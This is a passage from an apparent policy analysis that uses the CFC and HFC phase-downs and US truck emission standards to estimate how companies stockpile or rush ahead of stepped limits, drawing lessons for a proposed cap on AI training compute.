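| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 | 26 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 9 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 | 7 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

London dropped the small cut due in 1993 and brought the larger ones forward. Copenhagen then gave producers only thirteen months' notice of a fall from 100 percent to 25, which they could manage because they were already making less than half of what the limit allowed. (Output did not reach zero in 1996 partly because the treaty let producers go on supplying developing countries.)

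The figures show no sign of a rush before any of the steps, or of the jump in output that the green paradox models predict. Output peaked in 1987 at about 807,000 tons and fell every year after that, including the years just before the freeze, the 75 percent cut and the ban. Producers could legally have doubled their output in 1993 but did not. They could still have built up stocks if use fell faster than production. This is possible for CFC-12, since its output barely changed between 1991 and 1993 and then fell by 38 percent in 1994.

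The treaty's rules made its limits easier to tighten than to loosen. A vote to tighten them needed two thirds of the countries present, representing at least half of total consumption. The decision took effect six months after the official notice and bound every member, including those that had voted against it. Cancelling the 50 percent cut would have required the votes of countries representing two thirds of consumption. The requirement that members stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty also helped.

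None of this would have achieved much without substitutes. Many uses of CFCs had no proven alternative when governments signed the Protocol in 1987 (Norman, DeCanio and Fan, 2007, *Opportunities and Challenges for the 20th Anniversary of the Montréal Protocol*). An expert team convened by the US government that year estimated that new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Even that increase would have added relatively little to the price of a refrigerator, because the gas accounts for a small part of its cost.

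DuPont, one of the largest producers, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Output of HFC-134a, a replacement that contains no chlorine, rose from nothing in 1990 to 132,000 tons in 2000. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 85 percent of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals ended without a new chemical, through different technology, better containment or doing without. The four took part in the work they describe, and one ran the treaty's secretariat, so they may credit its institutions generously. Cost data from Norman and colleagues point the same way, though. In projects funded by the treaty's fund for developing countries, the cost of eliminating each unit fell over time, even though one might expect countries to do the cheapest projects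 first.

Early limits on CFCs therefore reduced emissions and also created a market for substitutes, which made later and larger cuts affordable. The closest substitute for a large training run is a method that produces an equally capable model with less compute, but that would bring back the danger the cap was meant to prevent. Smaller models specialised for particular commercial jobs would be a better parallel to chlorine-free refrigerants.

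### An estimate of the extra output

A producer that expects a limit can stockpile gas to sell after the limit takes effect. It can also make more gas to raise the baseline from which governments will measure the cuts. Under the 1987 schedule, each extra ton made in 1986 entitled a country to make an additional ton a year for four years and 0.8 tons a year for the next five, a total of eight tons by mid-1998, plus half a ton every year after that.

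Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund tried to measure this behaviour in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (2003; journal version 2005). They noted that world output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by an average of 3.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1982, after the first warnings about ozone, then grew by about 6 percent a year from 1983 to 1987, while governments were negotiating.

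The study treats the world as two players, the United States and everyone else, because only the United States published its own figures. In practice, "everyone else" means producers based in Western Europe and Japan. Each player chooses its output every year in response to the other's, in what economists call a Nash–Cournot game. For the United States, the equation is roughly:

US output = constant + b × (output of the rest of the world) + c × (oil price) + d × (US GDP)

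The oil price stands in for production costs and GDP for demand. The equation for the rest of the world has the same form. The important number is b, which Auffhammer and colleagues call aggressiveness. It is the extra tons one side makes when the other makes one more. They let b change between three periods: 1958–74, before anyone knew of the danger; 1975–82, when the danger was public but no treaty was planned; and 1983–87, when a treaty was in prospect. Each side's output affects the other's, so they estimated the two equations together and used energy consumption to separate cause from effect.

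| Extra tons made for each extra ton from the other side | 1958–74 | 1975–82 | 1983–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Rest of the world | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.78 |

American producers became less aggressive, and other producers became more so. Auffhammer and colleagues put the net effect at about 200,000 extra tons in the years before the Protocol. That is about 1 percent of all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the industry count up to 2000, and 5 to 6 percent of 1983–87 output. They conclude that countries that do not pad their baselines will make deeper cuts than those that do.

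### How far to trust the 200,000 tons

Most of the change in the table happened too early to be a response to the treaty. The rest of the world's response rose by 0.63 between the first and second periods and by 0.09 between the second and third. The third-period estimate has a standard error of about 0.25, so the 0.09 rise could easily be noise. The 200,000 tons reflect the whole change since 1958–74, including the earlier rise. Auffhammer and colleagues attribute the 1975–82 shift to the American aerosol ban, which most foreign producers did not face, and to foreign companies taking over markets that American companies had left.

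UNEP's *US Production of Group I CFCs* puts American output of all five CFCs in 1986 at 311,000 tons, weighted by ozone damage, while world output of the two main ones was 749,000 tons. A rough comparison of the third period with the second, instead of the first, suggests that the rest of the world made about 28,000 tons a year more than expected from its earlier behaviour, and the United States about 13,000 tons less. The net increase is at most 15,000 tons a year, or 75,000 over five years, and it would be smaller if the American figure covered only the two main gases.

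The model has other weak points. It rests on thirty annual observations, only five of them from the period that matters. In the textbook Cournot game, a firm usually makes less when its rival makes more, because the extra supply lowers the price. In this model each side makes more when the other does, which suggests that the equations partly reflect growth in demand that GDP does not capture. The slopes for 1983–87 also multiply to slightly more than one. Taken literally, if foreign producers made an extra ton, American producers would add 0.58 tons, foreign producers would then add another 1.03 tons, and output would keep rising without end.

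Output grew by nearly 8 percent in 1987, as fast as in any other year of the period. This growth is hard to explain as an attempt to inflate baselines, because the treaty based them only on 1986 output. Producers may have hoped until the signing that 1987 would count, or they may have been stockpiling, but ordinary demand is the simpler explanation. Output of CFC-113, an electronics solvent that the study leaves out, doubled between 1982 and 1987, probably in large part because chip manufacturing grew.

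Some padding is still likely, because producers had known for years that governments might freeze output at a past level. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, had estimated the cost of an American cap at the 1980 level. Auffhammer and colleagues also think they may have understated the effect, because their "rest of the world" includes factories in Canada, Norway and Sweden, which had their own aerosol bans. But the 200,000-ton figure is more likely too high than too low, and it is weak evidence about stockpiling before a step.

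### A baseline year already past

In its proposed rules, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 1987) explained that the treaty used 1986 as its baseline year so that nations would have no incentive to pad their baselines by raising production in 1987, during the talks. But governments had announced in 1985 that they would negotiate limits, so a producer with foresight could still have raised its output in 1986.

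There was one exception, for factories already under way. A developed country could add their output to its 1986 figure if it had begun or contracted for the work before the day of signing, had provided for it in national legislation before 1987, and finished the factories by the end of 1990. Nangle gives the Soviet Union's five-year plan as an example of what this allowed. Here too, the cutoff dates for starting work and passing legislation had passed by the time the text was final.

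For training compute, the equivalent is a freeze at the size of the largest run completed before the talks became public. Backdating would restrict developers far more than it restricted CFC producers. Output of the two main CFCs grew by 8 percent between 1986 and 1987, so going back a year made little difference. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a freeze backdated by one year would in effect be a cut to about a fifth of the current frontier, a limit the newest models would already exceed.

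The incentive to pad a baseline also depends on who benefits. Each country had its own CFC baseline, but a freeze at the industry's largest training run would apply to every developer, so a company that trained an enormous model to raise the limit would also raise it for its rivals. Padding would be more tempting if each company's annual budget depended on its own past use, or if later limits were percentages of the largest run. Companies could not raise a fixed limit, such as the 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft, by training larger models beforehand.

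Developers would also need to prove how large their past training runs were. The Protocol required each country to report its 1986 figures within three months of joining and accepted estimates where records were missing. Developers keep many training runs secret, and a company could exaggerate the size of a past run to get a higher limit, so inspectors would need dated training logs or data centre records.

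### The tax on stocks already held

A backdated baseline does not stop companies from buying early. The United States addressed this with a tax on CFCs, which became law on 19 December 1989 and took effect thirteen days later at $1.37 a pound. *CFC Phaseout*, a short account by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, puts that at about twice the price of the product. Congress raised the rate several times. Buyers who expected an increase would normally stockpile beforehand, so the law also taxed stocks. Anyone other than the manufacturer or importer who held the chemicals for sale or further manufacture on 1 January owed the new rate minus any tax already paid on them.

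*Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, an Internal Revenue Service study by Boroshok, shows how this worked. The tax on CFC-11 doubled on 1 January 1993, from $1.67 to $3.35 a pound. A dealer who bought a pound in December and still held it in January paid $1.67 in tax at purchase and $1.68 more in January, the same total as on a pound bought in the new year. That year 1,032 businesses paid $47.8 million in tax on their stocks. If they had all held CFC-11, their stocks would have totaled about 13,000 tons, or roughly a month of American production. The true total was larger because some of the chemicals were taxed at lower rates, but it does not suggest hoarding.

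American production fell by 38 percent in 1990, the first year of the tax, while the treaty required only that it stay at the 1986 level. The tax probably explains part of the fall, but it cannot explain all of it, because worldwide output of the two main CFCs also fell by about a third that year, and the American decline accounts for little more than half of that drop in tonnage.

The tax was also meant to capture the profits created by the quotas. A quota makes a product scarce and raises its price, which enriches the companies that hold it. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reported in 1988 that EPA officials expected up to $7.2 billion in added profits for CFC makers and wanted the government to claim them. A compute cap with generous grandfathering would similarly enrich the owners of the largest existing models.

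AI developers hold stocks of both chips and trained models. A rule about models would be a better parallel to the CFC tax than a levy on chips bought during the notice period, which would copy the tax more literally but penalise companies that wanted the chips to serve customers. If governments announced that no model trained above the final cap after the day of the announcement could stay in use once the cap took effect, a company would gain little by rushing to train models, just as a dealer gained little by stocking up on CFCs before a tax increase.

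Enforcing this would be harder than taxing drums of gas. Serving a large model to millions of customers takes many chips and is difficult to hide. Internal use, for example to improve training methods or generate training data for smaller models, would be much harder to detect.

### Smuggling after the phase-out

Banning a product in some countries but not others creates a reason to smuggle it. UNEP's *Annex A*, a summary of the final schedule, shows that developed countries had to stop making CFCs in 1996, but developing countries only in 2010. For those fourteen years, developing countries could legally make CFCs while millions of old refrigerators and car air conditioners in rich countries still needed refilling, and smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Europe.

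The size of the illegal CFC trade is uncertain, but the profit is easy to estimate. In 1993 the American tax alone was $7.39 a kilogram, at least four times the price of the gas in 1987. Recycled CFCs were exempt, so smugglers could avoid the tax by labeling new gas as recycled. American production fell from 311,000 weighted tons in 1986 to 676 in 1996, and even an illegal trade that customs officers considered large would have been small compared with that reduction.

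### Where a gas differs from a trained model

Leakage of a few percent was tolerable because of how CFCs do harm. Each ton does a little damage, and the damage adds up over a very long time. EPA's 1987 figures put the atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11 at 75 years, CFC-12 at 111 and CFC-115 at 380. If harm were strictly proportional to the total released, 200,000 extra tons would have made the problem about 1 percent worse. (The relationship was probably steeper than that. Nangle cites data from 1984 suggesting that twice as much CFC would deplete four to six times as much ozone.)

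Slow damage also gave governments time to correct a weak first agreement. EPA's middle projection, assuming no further regulation, was an ozone loss of 3.9 percent by 2025 and 39.9 percent by 2075. But no model had predicted the roughly 40 percent fall in springtime ozone over Antarctica since the late 1970s, and EPA was still leaving this ozone hole out of its risk estimates in December 1987. Governments revised the agreement in London less than three years later.

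A dangerous AI model might not allow that kind of correction. If the harm comes from one system that crosses some level of capability, the size of the largest training run matters much more than the industry's total compute. Yearly totals, like those recorded under the Protocol, could miss a rush entirely. In the earlier example of a developer with 100,000 chips, the two-year total is the same under every schedule.

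Trained models also differ from stockpiled CFCs in that using them doesn't deplete them. The owner can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, and anyone who steals them or downloads an open release has the whole model.

India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* reports that CFC use in developing countries with a grace period, excluding India and China, rose by 39 percent in the Protocol's early years, from 18,791 to 26,193 tonnes. The increase equalled only 2 percent of the reduction in industrialised countries, a small drawback for a concession that brought more governments into the treaty. But if a compute treaty gave some countries ten extra years, a single developer in one of them could train the model that everyone else had agreed not to build.

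## HFC stockpiling before each cut in Europe and the United States

CFC producers showed no sign of rushing before the Montreal Protocol's steps, perhaps because demand for CFCs was already collapsing. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, are a harder test because buyers still needed large amounts of them when the European Union and the United States began to limit them. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and both governments are cutting them in steps. Records show companies' purchases before each step and, for the United States, the amounts they still had in storage afterwards.

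Both schemes weight each gas by how much it warms the climate compared with the same mass of carbon dioxide. A tonne of R404A, a blend common in commercial refrigeration, counts as 3,922 tonnes of CO2, and a tonne of R32, which newer air conditioners use, counts as 675. The totals below are in millions of tonnes of CO2 equivalent (Mt CO2e).

### The European stock-up of 2014

The EU adopted its fluorinated gas (F-gas) Regulation in April 2014. Producers and importers needed quotas to put HFCs on the European market from January 2015, so buyers had about eight months before the limits began. The 2015 quotas froze the total at the 2009–12 yearly average of 183 Mt CO2e. The limit fell to 93 percent of that level in 2016, 63 percent in 2018 and 45 percent in 2021, and the original schedule ended at 21 percent in 2030.

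Importers stockpiled HFCs before the EU's limits took effect. HFC imports nearly doubled in 2014, to 122,781 tonnes or 260.9 Mt CO2e, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *EU: huge stockpiling of HFCs*. Imports of fluorinated gases had been falling since 2010, and the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015) attributes the jump largely to stockpiling. European production fell by 15 percent that year and exports rose, so not all of the extra imports added to European stocks. Even so, the supply of bulk HFCs (gas in containers rather than inside equipment) was 51 percent higher than in 2013, which means that buyers took in about six months' extra supply at the 2013 rate.

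The new rules also tripled the number of companies that had to report, to 468. Many of the newcomers imported equipment, which the bulk figures exclude, so better record-keeping probably explains only a little of the increase.

Bulk imports of fluorinated gases then fell by 40 percent in 2015 from an inflated 2014 level. Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%* reports that imports were still higher than in any other year since 2007 except 2014, and that HFC supply was nearly 12 percent above 2013. In 2015 companies sold 168 Mt CO2e under the quotas, 8 percent below the limit. The limit fell by 7 percent in 2016, and sales were still 4 percent below it, according to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2017* (2017).

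Prices of the common high-warming gases did not noticeably change in either year. The European Commission's report on the *availability of hydrofluorocarbons on the Union market* (2020) attributes this to the 2014 stocks. Europe's limit on HFCs therefore cost buyers almost nothing for two and a half years.

### The price jump of 2017

By 2017 the stocks were running out, and the biggest cut so far was due in January 2018. Prices of the four most common gases and blends rose from the middle of 2017 and peaked in early 2018 at 6 to 13 times their original level. Prices rose most for the gases with the strongest warming effect, as expected when quotas are measured in CO2 equivalent. These figures come from companies that voluntarily reported their prices, mostly in Germany and France, but the trend was the same in every country surveyed.

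The Commission reports that many companies were surprised by how fast prices rose, although the 2018 cut had been in the law since 2014. Some quickly bought large volumes, while others had nothing in reserve. Companies in Germany, Italy and Spain reported shortages in the second half of 2017, before the lower limit took effect. Prices fell during 2018, the first year of the cut, and by 2019 companies had almost no trouble getting the gas they wanted. At the end of 2019, equipment makers and service companies were still paying 4 to 6 times the 2015 price.

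There was therefore a second rush, but it brought in far less new gas than the first. The table compares the two using import figures for 2016 and 2017 from *Doors wide open* (2019) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime. One set of figures comes from companies' own reports and the other from customs records.

| | Before the first limit (2014) | Before the 2018 cut (2017) |
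|---|---|---|
| Limit in force during the rush | none | 170.3 Mt CO2e |
| Coming limit | freeze at the 2009–12 average | from 93 to 63 percent of that average |
| Increase in bulk imports over the year before | about 90 percent | 9 percent (company reports) or 18 percent (customs) |
| Extra imports | about 125 Mt CO2e | 12 Mt (company reports) or 26 Mt (customs) |
| Prices in the following months | flat | peak at 6 to 13 times the original level |

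The difference comes from the quota. In 2014 nothing stopped a company from importing as much as it could store. In 2017 a quota was in force, and the most the industry could legally do was use the 4 percent it had left unused the year before. Cooling Post reports that sales in 2017 were only 0.4 percent below the limit, so the industry used nearly all of that 4 percent.

Much of the second stock-up must have consisted of companies competing to store a nearly fixed amount of gas. The Commission's report describes distributors and users who filled their storerooms instead of using the gas and returning the bottles, until bottles became scarce. Polish officials found that companies in Poland had stored four times the country's annual consumption, perhaps partly to sell elsewhere. Because supply could barely grow, the hoarding raised prices. Anyone who bought near the peak lost money when prices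 fell, which may be why companies were reluctant to build up stocks again in 2019.

European companies have since stayed within the official limits. Sales in 2025 were 2 percent below the maximum, according to *European HFC phase-out remains on track* (Everitt, 2026).

### How much gas came in illegally

The official figures include only the gas that companies declare. Prices in Europe were many times higher than elsewhere, which gave smugglers the same incentive as in the CFC trade. The Commission found clear evidence of illegal imports but no reliable way to measure them.

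The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that companies placed 117.5 Mt CO2e of HFCs on the European market in 2018, 16.3 Mt more than the quota of 101.2 Mt. It started with the 119.4 Mt of imports in the customs data, subtracted exports (48.5 Mt) and exempt uses (14.2 Mt), and added European production (49.6 Mt) and the quota set aside for gas inside imported equipment (11.1 Mt). The excess covers only gas that passed openly through customs without a quota, so hidden smuggling would add to it.

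The last three numbers are from 2017 or earlier, because the agency had no data for 2018, and the result is sensitive to them. Equipment importers already held a large reserve of permits from earlier years, so they may have needed few new ones in 2018. If they needed none, the excess would be about 5 Mt. The import figure is also in dispute. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *The EU is on track for meeting its HFC phase-down obligation* cites a European Environment Agency figure of 111.8 Mt for 2018 bulk imports, which would lower the estimate by more than 7 Mt. But that figure relies on companies' own reports, which would leave out smuggled HFCs. The problem is real, but 16.3 Mt is only a rough estimate of its size.

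The HFC producer Honeywell said that smugglers brought in 10 Mt CO2e in 2015, which would mean that illegal trade began before the price jump. The timing would be odd, because legal importers left about 15 Mt of quota unused that year, though smuggled gas would help explain why they did not need all of their quota.

### The American steps of 2022 and 2024

In December 2020 the United States passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which limits consumption of HFCs (production plus imports minus exports) to a falling share of a baseline drawn mostly from 2011–13. The limit was 90 percent of the baseline in 2022 and 2023 and fell to 60 percent in 2024. It will fall to 30 percent in 2029 and reach 15 percent in 2036. Companies had about a year's notice of the first step and three years' notice of the second.

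The figures in the table come from EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026), a draft report published in July. They are in Mt CO2e, and the 2025 figures are preliminary. The consumption figures for 2020 and 2021 use a nearly identical measure from an older reporting system.

| Year | Limit on consumption | Consumption | Production | Imports | Stocks at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
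| 2020 | none | 309 | 228 | not given | not given |
| 2021 | none | 461 | 188 | not given | not given |
| 2022 | 273.5 | 255.4 | 180.4 | 121.0 | 380.3 |
| 2023 | 273.5 | 255.3 | 163.8 | 122.4 | 348.5 |
| 2024 | 181.5 | 171.8 | 125.7 | 87.5 | 286.8 |
| 2025 | 181.5 | 170.1 | 134.5 | 79.6 | 278.5 |

American HFC consumption rose by 49 percent in 2021, the last year without a limit. (EPA's text gives the increase as 150 percent, which does not match its own table.) As in Europe, the increase was about six months' extra supply. All of it came from abroad, as American production fell while net imports more than tripled, from 81 to 273 Mt. Recovery from the pandemic cannot explain much of the increase, because consumption in 2020 was only 2 percent lower than in 2019.

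EPA based each importer's share of the allowances on its best three years between 2011 and 2019, so importers could not increase their shares by buying more HFCs in 2021. This makes the American case cleaner evidence of stockpiling than anything in the CFC record.

Companies did not rush to stockpile before the second step, although the cut was more than three times as deep as the first. Imports grew by 1 percent in 2023, production fell by 9 percent, and companies reduced their stocks by 32 Mt in the twelve months before the limit dropped by a third. Arkema, a large producer, did not use 6.9 Mt of its allowances that year, more than a fifth of what EPA had given it. If it had expected a serious shortage in 2024, it could have used them to make or import gas and store it.

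The stocks were large enough to explain this calm. At the end of 2022 they equalled a year and a half of consumption. The extra purchases of 2021 can account for at most two fifths of that, so companies must already have had a good deal in storage. The true total was higher, because only producers, importers, exporters and recyclers report their stocks, which leaves out most of the contractors who service air conditioners.

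Companies also chose carefully which gases to store. EPA's *2022 HFC Data Hub* breaks the stocks down by gas, using a slightly earlier version of the data. HFC-143a, an ingredient of R404A and one of the strongest greenhouse gases in common use, made up nearly a quarter of the weighted total. The amount in storage was 17 times what the country added to its supply in 2022, compared with 1.4 times for HFC-125, about 1 for HFC-134a and less than 1 for HFC-32. The ratio for HFC-143a is partly a result of the stockpile, since companies with full tanks import little. A tonne of HFC-143a uses up more than six times as many allowances as a tonne of HFC-32, so it made sense to import it before allowances were required. The ordering effect in the fossil-fuel models has the same logic.

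### When the limits began to bind

Companies can use more gas than a consumption limit allows while they have stocks to draw on. Use, roughly estimated as each year's consumption plus that year's fall in stocks, was about 287 Mt in 2023, 234 Mt in 2024 and 178 Mt in 2025. The limit fell by 34 percent in 2024, but use fell by only about 19 percent and was still well above the new limit. Use dropped below the limit in 2025. The estimate leaves out recycled gas and contractors' own stocks, but prices also suggest that gas was not scarce in 2024. EPA found that standard cylinders of R-410A, the usual gas in older air conditioners, sold that year for a third of the price it had expected.

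Early stocks delayed when buyers felt the limit by about two and a half years in Europe and about three in the United States. A phase-down is supposed to work through scarcity, with higher prices giving people a reason to buy equipment that uses something else. The Commission concludes that low prices in 2015 and 2016 may have delayed the switch to alternatives. In 2019, after the second rush, some distributors reported weaker demand for the alternatives because R404A was widely available again, partly from stocks that companies had built up in fear of a shortage.

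Some of the switch to lower-warming gases went ahead despite the stockpiles. In Europe, the supply of R143a (HFC-143a), the main ingredient of R404A, fell in 2015 to 18 percent below its 2013 level, while supplies of R134a and R32 were well above theirs. Buyers had stocked up on all three gases by similar proportions in 2014, so the difference suggests that some were already moving away from R404A. Imports of the newest low-warming gases grew 5.5-fold between 2015 and 2018, though a separate law on car air conditioning caused much of that growth. In the United States, HFC-32 supply rose by 63 percent between 2022 and 2025 as manufacturers replaced R-410A. EPA attributes much of this change to rules that restrict which gases new equipment may use. When stocks keep prices down, manufacturers seem to need a direct rule of this kind before they change gases.

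A compute phase-down would probably have the same weak start. If a company had trained a very large model before the first limit, its customers could keep using it without noticing a shortage. Neither they nor the company would have much reason to invest in smaller, specialised models, the safest substitutes, until newer models trained at the cap outperformed the old one. A government that looked only at the size of new training runs would miss this delay and conclude that its limit was working.

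### One large rush and a smaller one

The derivation for dividing a cut into k steps assumed that each step sets off its own rush, whose size depends on the size of the cut. The HFC records do not fit that assumption. A freeze in Europe and a 10 percent cut in the United States each followed a jump of about half a year's supply. Later cuts of about a third each followed a modest rise in European imports and a rise of only about 1 percent in American imports.

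The rushes to stockpile were larger when no limit was yet in force. This supports the prediction that the leading developers would race hardest before the first step of a compute phase-down and that each limit would then hold back the next rush. The stockpiling also supports the view that companies respond to the whole schedule. Few buyers would store six months' worth of gas for a freeze alone, but doing so makes sense if they know that the limit will eventually fall by 79 percent.

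On that reading, a freeze on the day of the announcement would have prevented most of the stockpiling. The first European and American limits were mild enough to serve as freezes, and failed to only because they took effect eight and twelve months, respectively, after governments adopted them.

Two markets with two steps each are a small sample, and neither had a sudden cutoff. A comparison case is unlikely to appear, because countries also reduce HFCs in stages under the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement that brought HFCs into the Montreal Protocol. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, so the staged approach is popular and, judging by reported compliance, works. But nobody can tell from these data how large companies' stockpiles would have been if Europe had gone straight to 21 percent in January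 2015.

A sudden cutoff on the date of the first limit might have led companies to stockpile more HFCs than the phase-down did, or about the same amount. It would have taken away the years of legal supply that followed the first limit, so each company would have wanted a larger reserve. But companies that were already planning for the whole schedule may have bought as much in 2014 as they could pay for and store, in which case a cutoff would have changed little. If the cutoff had instead come on the date of the last step, buyers would have had 15 years to stock up with no limit.

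### Allowances that cannot be saved

American companies need an allowance for each tonne they produce or import. EPA issues the allowances every October for the following calendar year, and unused ones expire at the end of that year. A company therefore cannot save allowances from a year with a loose limit to use after a cut.

In Europe, importers saved permits issued under a higher HFC limit for use after the largest cut in the schedule. Since 2017, importers of air conditioners that already contain HFCs have needed authorisations from quota holders. An authorisation counts against the limit in the year a quota holder issues it, but the importer may use it later. Importers began collecting them while quota was still plentiful. At the start of 2017 they held a reserve equal to 22 percent of that year's limit, about twice what they needed for a year's imports. During 2018 the reserve grew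 to the equivalent of 36 percent of the 2019 quota. The price of an authorisation fell from over €40 per tonne of CO2 equivalent in 2018 to between €1 and €4 at the end of 2019.

An annual budget for training compute would raise the same choice. In the earlier example, the developer's budget halved in the second year, to 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer uses only half of the first budget and may save the rest, it can do a run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in the second year, as large as the first year's full budget allowed. If unused compute expired, the developer couldn't do this, but a single run could still draw on both budgets by starting in the first year and finishing in the second. That run could reach 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, so the rule would also need a limit on each run.

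One drawback of expiry is that it gives companies a reason to use allowances they would otherwise lose. Several of the largest American importers used almost exactly 100 percent of their allowances in 2023, although the country had more than a year's supply in storage. An AI developer with unused compute budget in December might likewise start a run that it would not have considered worthwhile in June.

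Letting AI developers sell their compute allowances would cause a bigger problem, because one developer could buy the budgets of many small ones and combine them for a single enormous run. In the United States, companies transferred 6.5 percent of the general supply of HFC allowances in 2023 and 12 percent in 2025. One importer, First Continental International, used seven times its allocation in 2025, mostly by acquiring allowances from others. These trades are harmless for a gas, since the total stays the same. In Europe, the number of companies in the bulk HFC market grew from just over 100 to about 2,500 in five years, and many of the new ones seem to belong to the same corporate groups. Compute budgets for newcomers would probably attract shell companies in the same way.

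Under a cap on each training run, which needs no allowances, permission to train a model above 10^26 FLOP expires automatically on the day that limit takes effect. American HFC allowances also expire, but companies can sell gas they already hold whenever they like. They entered 2024 with stocks equal to nearly two years of the new limit. Some have also used old gas to get new allowances, because EPA refunds allowances for exports. In 2025, companies claimed refunds on at least 5.6 Mt of gas that they had bought before 2022, when they needed no allowance to import it.

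Since 2020 the EU has prohibited the use of newly made R404A to service larger refrigeration systems, which took away much of the value of companies' remaining stockpiles. The equivalent for compute would be a date after which developers must withdraw models larger than the current limit. If that date came a year after each cut in the cap, customers would have time to switch, and a model that a company had rushed to train in the last month before the cut would earn money for one year instead of four.

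## Buying trucks and AI chips ahead of stepped rules

Stored refrigerant runs out, so the HFCs that companies bought early delayed the effect of the limits by about three years at most. A heavy truck lasts much longer. When the United States tightens its engine emission limits, the new limits apply only to new trucks, and anyone who bought one just before the deadline may drive it until it wears out. This exemption, called grandfathering, makes trucks a closer match for trained models than refrigerant is. AI chips also last for years. Since 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China in several rounds, usually with little or no notice.

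### Why trucking companies buy early

EPA completed its best-known truck standard in 2001 and applied it to model year 2007 engines. The standard cut permitted soot emissions from 0.1 to 0.01 grams per unit of engine work, and nitrogen oxides from 2.4 to 0.2. EPA expected a new truck to cost $3,230 more to buy and $4,600 more to run over its life. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000, and some analysts advised customers to buy trucks before the standard took effect.

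*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) models how trucking companies respond to such news. In the model, a company buys a truck if the truck's expected lifetime earnings, minus running costs and discounted to the present, at least equal the purchase price. It scraps the truck once running costs exceed earnings.

Suppose a rule raises the price of new trucks after a deadline. Companies then buy fewer trucks, the fleet shrinks and freight rates rise. A truck bought the day before the deadline earns the higher rates but cost the lower price. Companies expect this windfall, so they keep buying before the deadline until the extra trucks have lowered freight rates enough to cancel it. A larger price rise causes a larger rush. The low rates discourage purchases for some time after the deadline and force companies to retire their oldest trucks early.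 The fleet ends up the same size as it would have been without the rush.

Buying trucks early could raise or lower pollution. The trucks bought early are dirtier than the ones their owners would have bought later, but cleaner than the old ones they replace. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins did not estimate the net effect.

In trucking, the windfall disappears because anyone can buy another truck. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so their rush would probably end when they ran out of time or chips, with much of the windfall left. The slump in sales after a truck deadline brings the total back to what it would have been without the rush. Under a compute cap, developers would do no large runs after the deadline whether or not they had rushed, so every large run in the rush would add to the total.

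### How many trucks they bought

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins tested the model on monthly American sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class, from 1991 to 2015. They predicted each month's sales from GDP, the oil price, the calendar year and the month, then measured how far sales departed from the prediction around July 2007, which they treat as the start of the standard. Sales were about 4,450 trucks a month above the prediction in the seven months before and about 5,200 a month below it in the seven months after. The early buying came to about 31,000 trucks, or a little over two months' sales at the average of about 14,400 a month. The difference in size between the rise and the fall is not statistically significant.

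The estimate ranges from 11,000 to 44,000 early purchases, depending on whether the rush is assumed to have lasted four months, eight months or something in between. The oil price also rose by two thirds in 2007, and its effect could not be fully separated from that of the standard.

A more serious problem is the separate adjustment for each calendar year, which absorbs whatever was unusual about 2007 as a whole. Most of the months compared fall within 2007, so the method can show that the first half of the year was stronger than the second, but little about whether the whole year was strong or weak. The net effect of zero comes partly from this choice.

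The starting date is also in dispute. *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (Freeman, Robo and colleagues, 2022) puts it in January 2007, which fits the trade press of the time better. In March 2007, *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) described a rush that was already over. Buyers had moved replacements from 2007 into 2006, dealers had stocked up on trucks with the older engines, and analysts put the early purchases at about 55,000. If January is right, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins may have measured dealers selling off those stocks, while their adjustment for 2006 absorbed that year's boom. Their figure would then be too low.

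Freeman and colleagues doubt that the standard caused a rush. They worked for three environmental groups that wanted to answer the claim that emission rules eliminate factory jobs. They compare heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, which the standard did not affect. Sales of all heavy trucks were 38 percent higher than expected in the second half of 2006, but there was no significant slump in the first half of 2007. They argue that a rush only makes people buy earlier, so a rise without a later fall must have another cause.

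Freeman and colleagues' own figures for Class 8 trucks weaken this argument. Sales were 45 percent above expectation in the twelve months before January 2007 and 23 percent below it in the twelve months after, and both results are highly significant. They attribute this pattern to other causes, including the tendency of truck sales to fall before a recession. That tendency could explain much of the slump, since a recession began in December 2007, but it doesn't explain a boom in the class of truck that the standard made most expensive. Buyers probably bought some tens of thousands of trucks early, though nobody has measured the number well.

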